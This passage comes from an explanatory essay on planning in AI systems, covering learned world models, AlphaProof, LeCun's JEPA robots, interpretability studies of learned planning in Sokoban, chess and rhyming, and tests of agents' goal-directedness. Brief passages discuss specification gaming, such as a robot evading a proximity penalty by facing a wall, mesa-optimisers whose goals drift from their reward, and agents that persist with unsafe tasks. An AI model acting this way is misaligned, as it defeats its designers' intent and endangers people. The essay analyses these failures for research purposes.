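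A delivery robot's performance can be scored reasonably well, but the robot has no perfect simulator to practice in. If each practice delivery took six minutes, one robot would need 56 years to make 4.9 million of them. Many tasks don't even have a reasonable score. For example, nobody has a formula for a good apology, and a learned reward model only approximates people's opinions of one.

A learned world model can replace the simulator, as it did in MuZero, but outside games its errors become a serious problem, because a search picks the plan with the highest score, and some plans score well only because the model is wrong. Suppose a robot compares ten equally good plans, and its estimate for each is off by a random amount, typically about 1 point. The plan with the highest estimate will, on average, look 1.5 points better than it is. A more thorough search makes this overestimate larger,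 and with 1,000 plans it averages 3.2 points. Belrose and Pope's hospital system, which settles on cleaning the operating room forever, is an extreme example of this problem.

AlphaGo Zero was partly protected from errors in its value estimates because the rules of Go determined exactly which position followed each move, and searching deeper tended to expose a bad estimate. When a system plans with a learned model, a deeper search can make the plan worse, since each prediction builds on the errors of the one before. Engineers therefore have the system carry out one action and then plan again from what it observes, limit it to actions like those in its training data, or train the model on its own long chains of predictions.

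### Mathematics with a proof checker

Formal mathematics has the properties that made Go suitable. Lean, the proof checker that LeanPlan relies on, is a programming language for writing mathematical statements and proofs precisely enough for a computer to verify them. A statement written in Lean is an explicit goal, and the checker works out exactly what each step of a proof achieves.

To prove that the sum of two even numbers is even, a prover might begin by writing the numbers as 2*k* and 2*m*. Lean then requires a proof that 2*k* + 2*m* is twice some whole number. If the prover suggests *k* × *m* as that number, the algebra fails and Lean rejects the step. If it suggests *k* + *m*, Lean accepts the step and the proof is complete. The suggestions can come from a language model that is partly guessing. Wrong guesses slow the search, but Lean keeps them out of the finished proof.

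DeepMind's AlphaProof uses reinforcement learning, in a design based on AlphaZero, to learn which proof steps to try. The main difficulty was that mathematicians have written far fewer formal statements than a network needs for practice. To produce more, Hubert, Mehta and colleagues had a version of Google's Gemini model translate about a million problems in ordinary language into some 80 million Lean statements (*Olympiad-Level Formal Mathematical Reasoning with Reinforcement Learning*, 2025). Many translations must have changed the meaning of the original, but they can still serve as practice because Lean can check proofs of them just as well.

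At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for school students, the problems had to be translated accurately, so people wrote the Lean versions by hand. Google DeepMind (2024) reported that AlphaProof and a separate geometry program solved four of the six problems, a score equal to a silver medal. AlphaProof solved three of them, including the hardest, but took up to three days, while the students had two sessions of four and a half hours. Newer systems have since done much better, but few similar systems have methods documented as thoroughly as AlphaProof's.

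For each of the hardest problems, AlphaProof generated many variants, practised on them, and then returned to the original. Hubert and colleagues call this test-time reinforcement learning. It partly answers Sutton's complaint that a deployed model's weights never change, since AlphaProof's weights changed in response to its successes and failures while it was working on a problem.

LeanPlan, the 2026 system by Pereira and colleagues, divides the work in the same way but uses a general coding agent instead of a specialized theorem-proving network. The agent writes proofs about the planning heuristics, and Lean accepts or rejects each proof.

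This is probably the clearest case outside games of a statistical generator working towards an explicit goal. Someone still has to state the goal correctly. Lean will accept a valid proof of a statement that doesn't mean what its writer intended. LeanPlan's proofs are about a planning file, which may leave out real possibilities, such as a parcel falling off when the truck brakes.

### LeCun's objective-driven design

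LeCun wants to use explicit objectives in the physical world, where no checker exists. LeCun (2023) divides his proposed system into six modules. A perception module estimates the current state of the world, and a world model predicts future states. A cost module computes a number that the slides describe as "discomfort", and an actor looks for the sequence of actions with the lowest predicted cost. A short-term memory stores past states and their costs, and a configurator prepares the other modules for the task at hand.

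Leaving out the memory and the configurator, the calculation is

choose *a*₁, …, *a*ₙ to minimise *C*(*s*₁) + … + *C*(*s*ₙ)

where each *a* is an action, each *s* is the state the world model predicts after it, and *C* is the cost. Suppose the delivery robot's cost is 1 for every minute until the parcel arrives. At lunchtime the world model predicts seven minutes by the lift and five by the ramp, so the actor takes the ramp. At four o'clock it predicts three minutes by the lift, and the actor takes the lift. Neither the cost nor the actor has changed. A robot with only a policy would need to have learned both habits.

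Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* adds that every module should be differentiable, so that the program can calculate how a slight change in an action would change the predicted cost. The program can then improve a plan by small adjustments instead of testing unrelated alternatives.

LeCun's proposed system is in outline a classical planner, but it would learn what each action does, mostly from video, instead of relying on handwritten descriptions. Getting those descriptions was the main obstacle for the older programs.

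His group's method for this is the joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA). A JEPA model predicts a *representation* of the next video frame, a list of numbers that another network computes from the frame, rather than its pixels. Pixels include many details that nobody could predict, such as the position of every leaf on a tree. Training on representations lets a model leave out those details and predict where the objects are going.

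### Robots that plan towards a picture

In *V-JEPA 2*, Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025) tested this at Meta on real robot arms. They trained a network on more than a million hours of internet video, then trained a world model on under 62 hours of robot arm recordings that had no labels for tasks, rewards or success.

A person gives the robot a goal by supplying a photograph of the desired result. The objective is to minimise the distance between the representation of that photograph and the representation that the world model predicts. The program samples 800 possible actions at random, predicts the result of each, keeps those with the smallest distance, and samples again near them. After ten rounds, the arm carries out the chosen action, the camera takes a new picture, and the program plans again. This is another explicitly goal-directed design that depends on chance, since its plans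 start as random guesses.

The main comparison was with Octo, a policy trained to imitate human-controlled robots, which Assran and colleagues had trained further on the same collection of robot recordings. Each robot made ten attempts at each task in each of two laboratories, neither of which appeared in the training data:

| Task | Octo (policy) | V-JEPA 2 (planning) |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% |
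| Grasp a cup | 15% | 65% |
| Grasp a box | 0% | 25% |
| Move while holding a cup | 15% | 75% |
| Move while holding a box | 70% | 75% |
| Pick up a cup and place it | 15% | 80% |
| Pick up a box and place it | 10% | 65% |

Each figure comes from 20 attempts, so small differences mean little. The planner did better at picking up a cup and placing it than at just grasping one, but it had more help with the longer task. People supplied two intermediate photographs, one of the object in the gripper and one of it near its destination, and the program moved from one picture to the next after a fixed number of steps. People therefore did much of the long-range planning. Assran and colleagues also tried several camera positions by hand before finding one that worked.

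In a second comparison, the same planning method used Cosmos, a world model that generates video, and took four minutes to choose each action. It never completed a pick-and-place task. With V-JEPA 2, the method took 16 seconds per action and succeeded in 80% of pick-and-place attempts with a cup and 50% with a box. It planned only one action ahead with either model. Assran and colleagues explain that longer plans are difficult because prediction errors accumulate and the number of possible action sequences grows exponentially with their length.

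The successor, which Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *RoboJEPA*, published in October 2026, removed the intermediate pictures. The largest RoboJEPA world model has 8 billion weights, against 300 million for the earlier one, and its training data came from 12 kinds of robot. It received a single photograph of the final result. Zholus and colleagues also tested two policies that follow written instructions, π0-FAST and π0.5:

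| Success on a real robot arm | π0-FAST | π0.5 | RoboJEPA, 8 billion weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grasp | 22% | 5% | 67% |
| Lift an object | 12% | 0% | 50% |
| Pick and place | 40% | 53% | 27% |

Zholus and colleagues warn that the policies are a reference point and not a direct comparison, since a photograph and a sentence give a robot different information and the systems were trained differently. Still, the policies did best at pick-and-place, the hardest task but also the most common in their training data, where instructions containing "lift" were rare. The planner did worse as the task got longer. Its 27% on pick-and-place from one picture is well below V-JEPA 2's result with three, though the two experiments differed in other ways.

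Zholus and colleagues also ran a version of the blocked-corridor test in simulation. They put a kitchen appliance between a robot arm and its target, so that the arm would get stuck if it moved straight towards the target. Their first models were unreliable, and a larger model could do worse than a smaller one. Those models were trained to predict only two steps ahead from their own predictions. When the final stage of training extended this to ten steps, the arm went around the appliance with the larger models, but it still mostly got stuck on the wrong side with models of fewer than 300 million weights. All the models were tested with the same search and goal, so the failures came from the world model.

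*Slot-JEPA*, another paper from October 2026, changes the world model to represent a scene as separate objects instead of a grid of image patches. On four families of tasks with a simulated robot arm, its model succeeded 86.1% of the time, compared with 35.2% for V-JEPA 2.1, an updated version of Meta's model. Part of the gain came from a better predictor, which raised V-JEPA 2.1 to 58.3% while it still used patches. These figures suggest that the design had plenty of room for improvement in late 2026, but a simulated arm is an easier test than a real one.

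### AMI Labs

LeCun left Meta in late 2025 to build world models at his own company, AMI Labs, and now argues that language models will not lead to real intelligence. *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reports that the company raised about $1 billion in its first funding round. It has shown much less than that sum might suggest. ClawBeat's *World model companies are keeping a lot of secrets* (2026) reports that Michael Rabbat, AMI's vice-president for world models and one of the researchers behind V-JEPA 2, told a conference in September 2026 that the company was in a "research and building phase" and was not discussing product plans. AMI had explored manufacturing, biomedicine and software for doctors through partnerships.

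Begeek's *World models* (2026) notes that partners and suppliers of such companies sometimes don't know what the companies are building, and suggests that they stay silent to keep competitors away. Whatever the reason, outsiders have nothing to measure. The research is more open. Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026) describes papers from LeCun's circle in May 2026 that gave the JEPA approach a firmer mathematical basis but found that current models remain brittle. The published robot results from V-JEPA 2 and RoboJEPA came from Meta.

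### Whether a written cost makes a system safer

In the subtitle of his 2024 Harvard lecture, LeCun promises systems that can learn and plan "yet are steerable and safe". He reasons that an objective-driven system chooses its actions only by minimising a cost function, so engineers can add terms that penalise dangerous outcomes. He calls these terms guardrails, and they will apply to every plan the system considers. A language model has no equivalent place for such rules. Training can make bad outputs less likely, but the basic program does not check an output against a list of forbidden results before producing it.

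An explicit objective is an advantage for some purposes. Anyone can give RoboJEPA a new goal by supplying a new photograph, without changing its weights, and engineers can inspect a plan before the robot carries it out. If the delivery robot drives too close to people, engineers can raise the penalty for doing so without retraining anything.

But a system that reliably minimises a cost function is only as safe as that function. Suppose the engineers penalise the robot for every person its camera detects within half a metre. The robot can reduce the penalty by keeping away from people or by driving with its camera facing the wall. A more capable system would have more such options. Even a well-meant objective, such as minimising human pain, would be satisfied by permanently sedating everyone. People can add a term for each loophole they foresee, but the system's search considers far more plans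 than they do and may find loopholes they missed.

The guardrail also checks only the states that the world model predicts, so if the model fails to predict that a trolley will tip over, the plan passes the check and the trolley tips over. Searching for the best plan makes this more likely than picking one at random would, for the same reason that the best of 1,000 plans looks better than it is. A proof checker avoids this problem because it examines the finished proof, whereas a robot has to judge its plan before carrying it out.

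In the robots built so far, the objective is also much harder to read than LeCun's diagram implies. "Make the scene match this photograph" is a clear instruction, but what counts as a match depends on a learned network that describes each small patch of the image with more than a thousand numbers. Engineers can read the line of code that compares two of these descriptions and still not know which differences it will miss.

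## Planning found inside trained networks

Programmers wrote the search routines in AlphaGo Zero, V-JEPA 2 and RoboJEPA. Other networks have no search routine, written goal or separate world model, only weights that training adjusted towards higher reward. If such a network can learn to plan, that casts doubt on the premise that a statistical system merely produces likely output. Evidence of planning has to come from the network's *activations*, the numbers it computes between input and output.

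### A test for planning, and a network that plays Sokoban

*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) sets three conditions for saying that an agent plans. The agent must form plans (sequences of possible future actions), evaluate them by predicting their consequences, and let them guide its actions. The network can make these predictions in any way, so the definition doesn't require a separate world model.

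They applied the test to Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets in a small walled grid. The player can't pull, so a box pushed into the wrong corner stays there and the puzzle can't be solved. In general, Sokoban is PSPACE-complete, as hard as the planning problems in Bylander's proof.

The network is recurrent, meaning it carries activations over from one move to the next. Its activations are laid out like the board, in three layers with 32 numbers for every square. It runs through all three layers three times before each move. It was trained with reinforcement learning over 250 million moves.

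To look for plans, the researchers trained *linear probes*, which make a prediction from a weighted sum of activations. One probe predicted whether the player would later push a box off a given square, and in which direction. It used only the 32 activations for that square and had 160 weights, far too few to solve Sokoban by itself. Probes trained on the raw board did much worse, so the network must have computed most of this information.

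When the predictions were drawn as arrows on the board, they usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets, and these routes changed while the network was computing. In one level, the arrows first followed an obvious route that turned out to be impossible, then switched to a longer one. In another, the boxes' planned routes swapped targets. These are selected examples, but the researchers also ran a more systematic test. They made the network stand still for five moves, which gave it 15 extra rounds of computation, and the decoded routes matched its later behaviour better and better.

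Finally, they tried to change the network's plan. They built levels with a short and a long route, and the network normally took the short one. On the short route, they added the probe's pattern for "never" to the activations. At the start of the long route, they added the pattern for a single step in the right direction. The table gives the share of levels the network then solved by the long route, with random patterns of similar size for comparison.

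| Layer changed | Player's route: probe pattern | Player's route: random pattern | Box's route: probe pattern | Box's route: random pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

Random patterns often worked too, so part of the effect may come from simply disrupting the short route. But their success varied enormously, and the probe patterns were much more reliable. The researchers had also marked only the first step of the long route, and the network computed the rest.

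The network's development during training fits the same account. In copies saved during the first 50 million moves, extra thinking time reliably helped the network only once the probes could decode its plans well. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024) found that the benefit of thinking time appeared within 70 million steps in a similar network. With further training, the benefit grew on hard levels and shrank on medium ones, presumably because the network had learned to solve medium levels without the extra time.

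### How the network builds a plan

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, worked out much of the mechanism in a network of the same design. They didn't need probes. The network has 96 *channels*, each holding one number per square, and 59 of them store pieces of routes. A high value in a "box right" channel means a box on that square will be pushed to the right.

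The weights between channels extend these routes. A high value for "right" on one square raises the value for "right" on the next square, where the push would put the box. The weights therefore contain part of a world model, although nobody built one in. The routes grow forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets until they meet.

Searching from both ends saves an ordinary program a lot of work. With three options at each step, a ten-step search from one end covers 3¹⁰ = 59,049 routes, while two five-step searches cover only 2 × 3⁵ = 486. The network also extends many chains at once.

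Walls produce negative values, which spread back along a chain and erase its last few steps so that another route can take over. If two routes for the same box remain, their channels suppress each other until only the stronger route is left.

When the researchers erased what the 59 route channels had stored from earlier steps, the network's success rate fell by 57.6%. Erasing the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5%, while erasing a random 37 of the route channels reduced it by 41.3%. The researchers also multiplied the route-extending weights by 1.4, after which the network solved a 40 × 40 level, though it had trained only on 10 × 10 boards.

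Each of these rules is a simple rule of thumb, such as "keep going right unless there is a wall". But the network applies the rules to squares the box has not reached yet and, before making the first push, drops a route that fails. The simplicity of the rules is not evidence against planning, because a classical planner also consists of simple steps.

Taufeeque and colleagues go further and call the network a *mesa-optimiser*, a learned system that pursues a goal through internal reasoning. Its goal differs slightly from what its training rewarded. The reward subtracted 0.1 for every step, but the route channels don't represent length. The network usually takes the shorter route because the chain for that route connects first, and the researchers exploited this to make it take a longer one.

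The claim seems reasonable for this network, but its design suits planning unusually well because its activations line up with the board and it repeats its computation before each move. Bush and colleagues also report signs of planning in a more ordinary network and in a simple version of Pac-Man. They leave open whether a generic network would learn to plan in a generic environment.

### Look-ahead in a chess network

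Leela Chess Zero's policy network is a harder case to study. It has 109 million weights and no repeated computation, and it learned by copying the choices of a search. It could have learned to look ahead as the search does, or picked up thousands of rules of thumb, such as attacking two pieces at once with a knight.

Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, tested the network Leela on positions where rules of thumb were likely to fail. They started with 900,000 puzzles, removed those that a weaker network could solve, and kept those that Leela solved, which left about 22,500. In one, White moves a knight to the square g6, Black's only reply is to take it with a pawn, and White then gives checkmate by moving a rook to h4. If Leela looks ahead, information about h4 should affect its decision to play the knight move.

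The network keeps separate activations for each square, so the researchers could test this by *activation patching*. They ran the network on a slightly altered position in which the best move was different, then copied the activations for one square into a run on the original position. When they did this in one middle layer for the square where White's second move lands (h4 in the example), the log-odds of the correct first move fell by an average of 1.88, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. Among the 61 squares with no special role, the largest drop was 0.55.

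They also found that one *attention head*, a component that moves information between squares, often carries some of this information from the destination of the second move back to the destination of the first. Setting the connection between those two squares to zero cut the log-odds of the correct move by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles, a much larger effect than zeroing the head's other 4,095 connections together.

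A probe on Leela's network identified the destination of White's second move with 92% accuracy before White had made the first. The same kind of probe was 15% accurate on a network with random weights. Chess players would call this looking one full move ahead, but Jenner and colleagues count each side's turn separately and call it two. The 92% applies only to puzzles with a single best line that Leela had solved, so it doesn't measure how often the network looks ahead in ordinary play.

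These results are hard to explain by rules that respond only to the present position. But Jenner and colleagues had tested for look-ahead along only one line of play and had not shown that the network compares lines. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) examined both longer look-ahead and positions with more than one promising line. Probes found some information about the player's fourth move (the seventh turn), but with low accuracy. In 609 puzzles with two promising lines, disrupting the squares used by one line often made the network choose the other. The mechanism also varied with the type of position. The attention head that Jenner and colleagues had found mattered most when the opponent captures the piece that has just moved.

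### Winning moves that the network overrides

The same network can find a winning move and then not play it. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek examined this problem in the study that included their tournaments between cut-off versions of Leela. They applied the network's output stage to its activations after each layer to see which move it would have chosen at that point. In many puzzles, the correct move ranked first in a middle layer but not in the final one. Using filters like those of Jenner and colleagues, they collected 8,648 of these "forgotten" puzzles, along with 23,601 that the network solved.

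Of the forgotten solutions, 87.3% involved a sacrifice, and the network usually played a quiet move instead. The look-ahead was mostly intact. Patching gave the same pattern as in solved puzzles, and probes could still read the later move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in solved ones. In 97% of the forgotten puzzles, the network's estimate of its winning chances was higher after the correct move than after the move it chose.

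The later layers increasingly favoured safe play. When the researchers pushed the activations in one late layer away from guarding against the opponent's threats, the network solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the network with the same change solved 519 that it had previously missed and failed 129 that it had previously solved.

This is good evidence that a preference for safe moves helps to override the solutions. But with the change, the network also solved 34.4% of the general puzzles that no layer had solved before, so the change did more than recover moves the network had already found. Puzzles are chosen for their striking winning moves, so making the network favor riskier moves should help with puzzles in general.

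Look-ahead can work and still be outweighed by a habit, as a simplified calculation shows. Suppose look-ahead adds 3 to the score of a sacrifice and a habit of safe play adds 4 to the score of a quiet move. The softmax formula then gives the sacrifice a probability of e³/(e³ + e⁴) ≈ 27%, so the network plays the quiet move. If the habit's contribution falls by 2, the sacrifice's probability rises to 73%, although the look-ahead has not changed.

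The training objective did not favour the quiet moves either. When Sandmann and colleagues ran the search that produces Leela's training targets on the forgotten puzzles, it gave the correct move an average of 93.1% of its visits. The preference for quiet moves probably came from ordinary games, in which sacrifices rarely work, and carried over to positions where it does harm. So finding a planning mechanism inside a network is not enough to predict its behaviour, and a network that plays a bad move may still have planned.

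### Rhymes and articles in language models

A language model writing a rhyming couplet might improvise until the last word, or it might pick a rhyme first and write towards it. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic investigated which of these the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku does. *What's the plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026) describes the Anthropic researchers' main example, in which the model followed the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

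The Anthropic researchers broke the model's activations into *features*, components that each tend to respond to one concept. Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model wrote any of the second line. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit", so the earlier words changed along with the rhyme. In 25 other poems, adding the features for a chosen word made the line end with it 70% of the time. But the researchers found features for planned words in only about half the poems they examined, and outsiders can't repeat the experiment because the model is closed.

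In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) propose a strict definition of planning. An internal representation of a later word must cause the model both to produce that word and to write a context that fits it. They call the first condition forward planning and the second backward planning.

A simple example is the prompt "Someone who handles financial records is", which the model should continue with "an" only if it is going to write "accountant". Among the open Qwen-3 models, the 14-billion-weight version chose "an" in more than 80% of cases that needed it, while the two smallest always wrote "a". Switching off the features for the planned noun made the correct "an" less likely, which is evidence that the model plans one word ahead.

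Couplets gave weaker results. Hanna and Ameisen changed the rhyme features at the end of the first line, which made the larger models produce a new rhyme about 40% of the time. But the words leading up to the new rhyme suited it no better than the original words did. These models apparently stored the required sound and usually selected the rhyming word only near the end of the line.

Pretraining may put little pressure on models to plan. If a model predicts "a" where the training text has "an", its next prediction still starts from "an". A model trained by reinforcement learning on its own text has to continue from its mistakes, so it may face more pressure to plan.

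### What a probe can and cannot show

A probe can show that activations contain information about a later word, but not that the model uses that information. Hanna and Ameisen give the example of a model that only writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could predict its output many steps ahead, although nothing in the task requires planning.

In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) found this gap in real models. In the largest Qwen, Llama and Gemma models they tested, probes could read the coming rhyme much better at the line break than at the positions just after it. They then tried patching, for example by copying activations from a run on a line ending in "fear" into a run on the same line ending in "fright". If the model was using the copied information, its next line should rhyme with "fear". The table gives the share of lines that switched to the new rhyme.

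| Model | Patched at the last word | Patched at the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |

Only Gemma-3-27B made much use of the rhyme information at the line break. The other models took the rhyme from the last word of the first line when they needed it, and the information that the probes had found at the line break had almost no effect. Each figure comes from only five pairs of prompts, but the gap between Gemma-3-27B and the others is too large for that to matter much.

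Probes can also give weight to channels that merely correlate with a plan, as Taufeeque and colleagues found with earlier probes in Sokoban. Attempts to change the player's next move succeeded 53.2% of the time when made directly through the route channels, compared with 20.7% using the probe.

Interventions can also mislead, especially when they are made close to the output. In *Planning or Improvisation?*, Jacopin (2026) repeated the Anthropic experiment on open models with 0.6 to 2.6 billion weights. Adding a word's features just before the rhyme could make some of the models produce that word, but this can happen without a plan, because the features act directly on the next word. When Jacopin added them at the line break instead, the new line began with that word in 703 of 720 samples, and the rhyme stayed the same. Jacopin then replaced all the activations at the line break with those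 from a poem with a different rhyme. Only 11 of 1,260 lines switched to the new rhyme, compared with 4 without the replacement.

Maar and colleagues tested 23 open models and reached a more optimistic conclusion. They call implicit planning "a universal mechanism" that appears in models with about 1 billion weights or more. Their interventions changed both the rhyme and the words before it. But the interventions worked consistently at the last word of the first line, where they may have changed the model's record of the word to rhyme with rather than a plan.

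Another of their tests avoids this problem. They removed the first line and the final rhyming word, then asked each model to complete what was left. Every model chose a word with the original rhyme more often than chance. The wording of the line therefore led towards the rhyme, though the test can't show how early the model settled on it.

### How many steps fit inside one pass

Rhyming requires little planning, and a model could handle much of it with rules of thumb about sounds and common phrases. *The Depth Ceiling* (Xu, Jettkant and Ruis, 2026) tests models on a task without these shortcuts. Several equally long chains of points lead away from one starting point. The model receives the links between points and the last point of one chain, and must name the first point after the start on that chain without writing out any reasoning. The chains look alike near the start, so the model has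 to trace the connection internally.

A small network trained from scratch learned to do this for three steps. GPT-4o reached five after further training on the task, and GPT-5.4 reached seven with only a few examples. The standard was generous, since a model passed if it did detectably better than chance with any number of chains.

Discovering the method seems harder than carrying it out. Models trained on six-step problems never did better than guessing, while some trained on five-step problems could solve problems with up to eight steps. Earlier researchers had trained small networks to handle at least 15 steps by mixing easy and hard problems in training.

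When Xu and colleagues instead trained models to write out each step, the models learned to solve 20-step problems after only 20 updates. Gemini's long written reasoning in the contest against classical planners probably served the same purpose. Xu and colleagues think the limit on unwritten planning is good for safety, because people have a chance to read longer plans if models have to write them down.

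## How consistently language models pursue the goals they are given

A language model may be able to plan and still use little of that ability on the task it is given. Its score on the task alone can't show this, because a bad result may come from a lack of skill or from a failure to use the skill it has. Several groups of researchers have tried to separate the two causes.

### Scoring a model against its own abilities

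Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, define goal-directedness as the tendency to use available resources and abilities to achieve a given goal. Their measure compares a model's actual return with the best return its own abilities would allow:

GD = (actual return − random return) / (best return with those abilities − random return)

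A model scores 0 if it does no better than it would by choosing at random, and 1 if it uses its abilities fully, even if it does the task badly because those abilities are poor.

Suppose a model must build the tallest tower it can from two of several blocks. Choosing blocks at random gives an average of 15 cm. The model measures well enough to average 17 cm, but it actually averages 16.5 cm, so its GD is 1.5/2 = 0.75. A second model measures so poorly that the best it could average is 16 cm. It achieves that, so its GD is 1 even though its towers are shorter.

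Nobody can observe the best possible return, so the researchers estimated it by testing each ability separately. In the tower task, the blocks are 5 to 10 cm tall, and a measurement is typically off by 10% of the block's height, so averaging several measurements gives a better estimate. The researchers first asked each model only to estimate the height of one block, and recorded its errors. A simulation then added errors of that size to the true heights and picked the two blocks with the highest estimated heights. Its towers represent what the model could build if it measured as carefully as it did when that was its only task.

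In a second task, the model had to divide the blocks into two towers of nearly equal height. In a third, it had to build those towers while the program replaced one in five of its actions with a random one and sometimes inserted text from Wikipedia as a distraction. A fourth task combined all of this with measuring. No task had more than five blocks.

The researchers tested eight models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025, all now several generations old. Most did not fully use their abilities, especially when they had to gather information. Every model took significantly fewer measurements of each block when measuring was only the first step of a larger task. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to a full score.

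In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured five blocks once each, wrote that it should probably measure them again, and then started building. Two of its readings were 10.17 and 10.29 cm, far too close to rank because each reading could easily be off by a centimetre. Another was 11.32 cm, for a block that can't be taller than 10 cm. Averaging nine readings per block would have cut the typical error to a third.

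Long inputs did not explain the drop. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" helped somewhat, but it still performed well below what its abilities allowed. Telling it that its answer didn't matter made it do worse. The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks, which suggests that the measure reflects something more general than the peculiarities of one task.

Still, a low score does not necessarily mean that a model lacks goals. Everitt and colleagues point out that developers may have trained models to keep their answers short and finish promptly, which would discourage careful measurement. The measure also assumes that a model understands how the smaller jobs fit together. The logs mostly support this assumption, though the models needed a hint that their first idea for arranging the blocks might not be the best.

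### Stopping too early and going too far

*Push Your Agent* (Cai, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested persistence in newer models. An agent had to find a set number of items of a certain kind, from 10 to 100, in the code of real software projects. It succeeded only when a separate program had verified that many different items.

GPT-5.4 succeeded on 30.6% of the 36 tasks in one basic agent program and 16.7% in another, where about two-thirds of its submissions were duplicates. Blocking agents from stopping early did not make them reliable on the larger tasks. But when the surrounding software also recorded the agent's submissions and the search results it had seen, success rose to between 69% and 78% for all three GPT models tested. Since the language models were the same, much of the failure seems to have come from poor record-keeping. Two commercial coding agents, Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6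 and Codex with GPT-5.4, completed many of the 50-item tasks, but when the target was 100 items, they completed only 3 of 9 in each test condition.

An agent can also be too persistent. *Just Do It!?* (2025) found that agents operating a computer often pursued a task even when it was infeasible or unsafe, a fault the paper calls blind goal-directedness. Language models graded separately whether an agent set out to do the undesirable thing and whether it finished. The distinction also matters here because an agent that fails to finish a harmful task may still have pursued it steadily.

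### A language model in a maze

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Raghu Arghal and colleagues studied one model in much more detail. GPT-OSS-20B, a small open model that OpenAI released in 2025, had to reach a goal square in a grid drawn with text characters. It could see the whole grid and chose one move at a time. The grids ranged from 7 × 7 to 15 × 15 squares and from completely open to full mazes.

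The model's accuracy, the share of its moves that lay on a shortest route, fell from 97.3% on the smallest grids to 78.7% on the largest, and from 100% on grids without walls to 66.6% in full mazes. Rotating or reflecting a grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference. A model that relied on a habit such as "go right and then down" would have done worse on some of these versions.

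The researchers then put a locked door in the way, so the model had to fetch a key first. It succeeded in all 100 runs. Fetching the key often means moving away from the goal, so this is good evidence that the model can pursue one thing for the sake of another.

When the researchers removed the door but left the now-useless key, the model reached the goal in 98.9% of runs but still picked up the key in 17%. Three-quarters of its unnecessary moves were towards the key. In another set of grids, two equally short routes led to the goal, one with a key on it, and the model picked up that key 67.3% of the time. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model had learned to associate keys with progress from text about games, and that the instruction to reach the goal didn't always override the association. An instructed goal can therefore guide a model's behaviour even while associations learned in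 training interfere with it, much as Leela's preference for safe moves competed with its look-ahead.

These results don't show what the best models can do. *From Pixels to BFS* (2026) reports that on a different test, which uses pictures of mazes, GPT-5.5 solved 96% with a medium amount of reasoning but only 15% with reasoning switched off.

### What the model represents and what it does with it

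An agent that is pursuing its goal can still make a bad move if its internal map of the grid is wrong. Arghal and colleagues therefore trained probes to reconstruct the grid from GPT-OSS-20B's activations. The probes identified about 70% of squares correctly. On average, they placed the agent and the goal within two squares of their true positions, but they often missed walls.

The researchers then checked whether each of the model's wrong moves would have been right on the reconstructed map. On average, 57.9% would have been. This suggests that many failures came from an imprecise representation of the grid rather than a failure to pursue the goal, but the figure probably overstates how many. In an open grid, two of the four directions often lead towards the goal, so some bad moves will be right on a slightly wrong map by chance. Overall, the model's moves fitted the real grid better than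 the reconstructed one.

A second kind of probe predicted the model's next move correctly 41.5% of the time before the model had written any reasoning, and 66.5% of the time afterwards. It predicted five moves in a row only 7.3% of the time, though guessing would succeed about 0.1% of the time. The researchers also tried to change the model's behaviour by patching its activations, but these experiments were preliminary and worked only when every layer was patched at once. The study therefore shows that the model contains information about the map and its upcoming moves, but not how it uses that information.

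Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, followed up this work with the same model on a 9 × 9 grid with a key and a door. They estimated where the model believed it was from its activations, and how much it valued each square from its choices. They then calculated how much value each move gave up compared with the best move given those beliefs. This loss, the belief-action gap, averaged 0.467 when the model had to move immediately and 0.268 when it reasoned first.

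The improvement did not come from a clearer picture of the grid, since after reasoning the probes located the agent exactly only 13.1% of the time, down from 34.8%. In three examples, the model correctly reported that a wall blocked the direction it had chosen and went that way anyway. The value estimates are rough. They predicted the model's moves in new situations only 45.2% of the time, against 25% for guessing, so comparing the results before and after reasoning is more informative than looking at either result alone.

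Editing the model's activations had little effect on its choices, but its written reasoning had a much clearer effect. When Okcu and colleagues interrupted the reasoning early and forced the model to choose, it gave the move it eventually chose a probability of only 0.35. This rose to 0.92 over the last quarter of the reasoning. The choice usually settled about halfway through. When they inserted reasoning from a different situation, the model chose the move that suited that reasoning.

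A gap between information and action also appears in other settings, and *Reading Right, Acting Wrong* (2026) found that it was the main source of error for every strong system it tested. Some systems failed to combine facts they had read correctly, and some followed irrelevant cues. In a simulated household, one system read the situation almost perfectly. Telling it the next sub-goal raised its score by 16 points, while giving it more facts about the situation did not. The delivery robot would have the same problem if it knew that the lift was shut, the ramp was open and the parcel had to go upstairs, but still waited at the lift.

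### Who decides what the goal is

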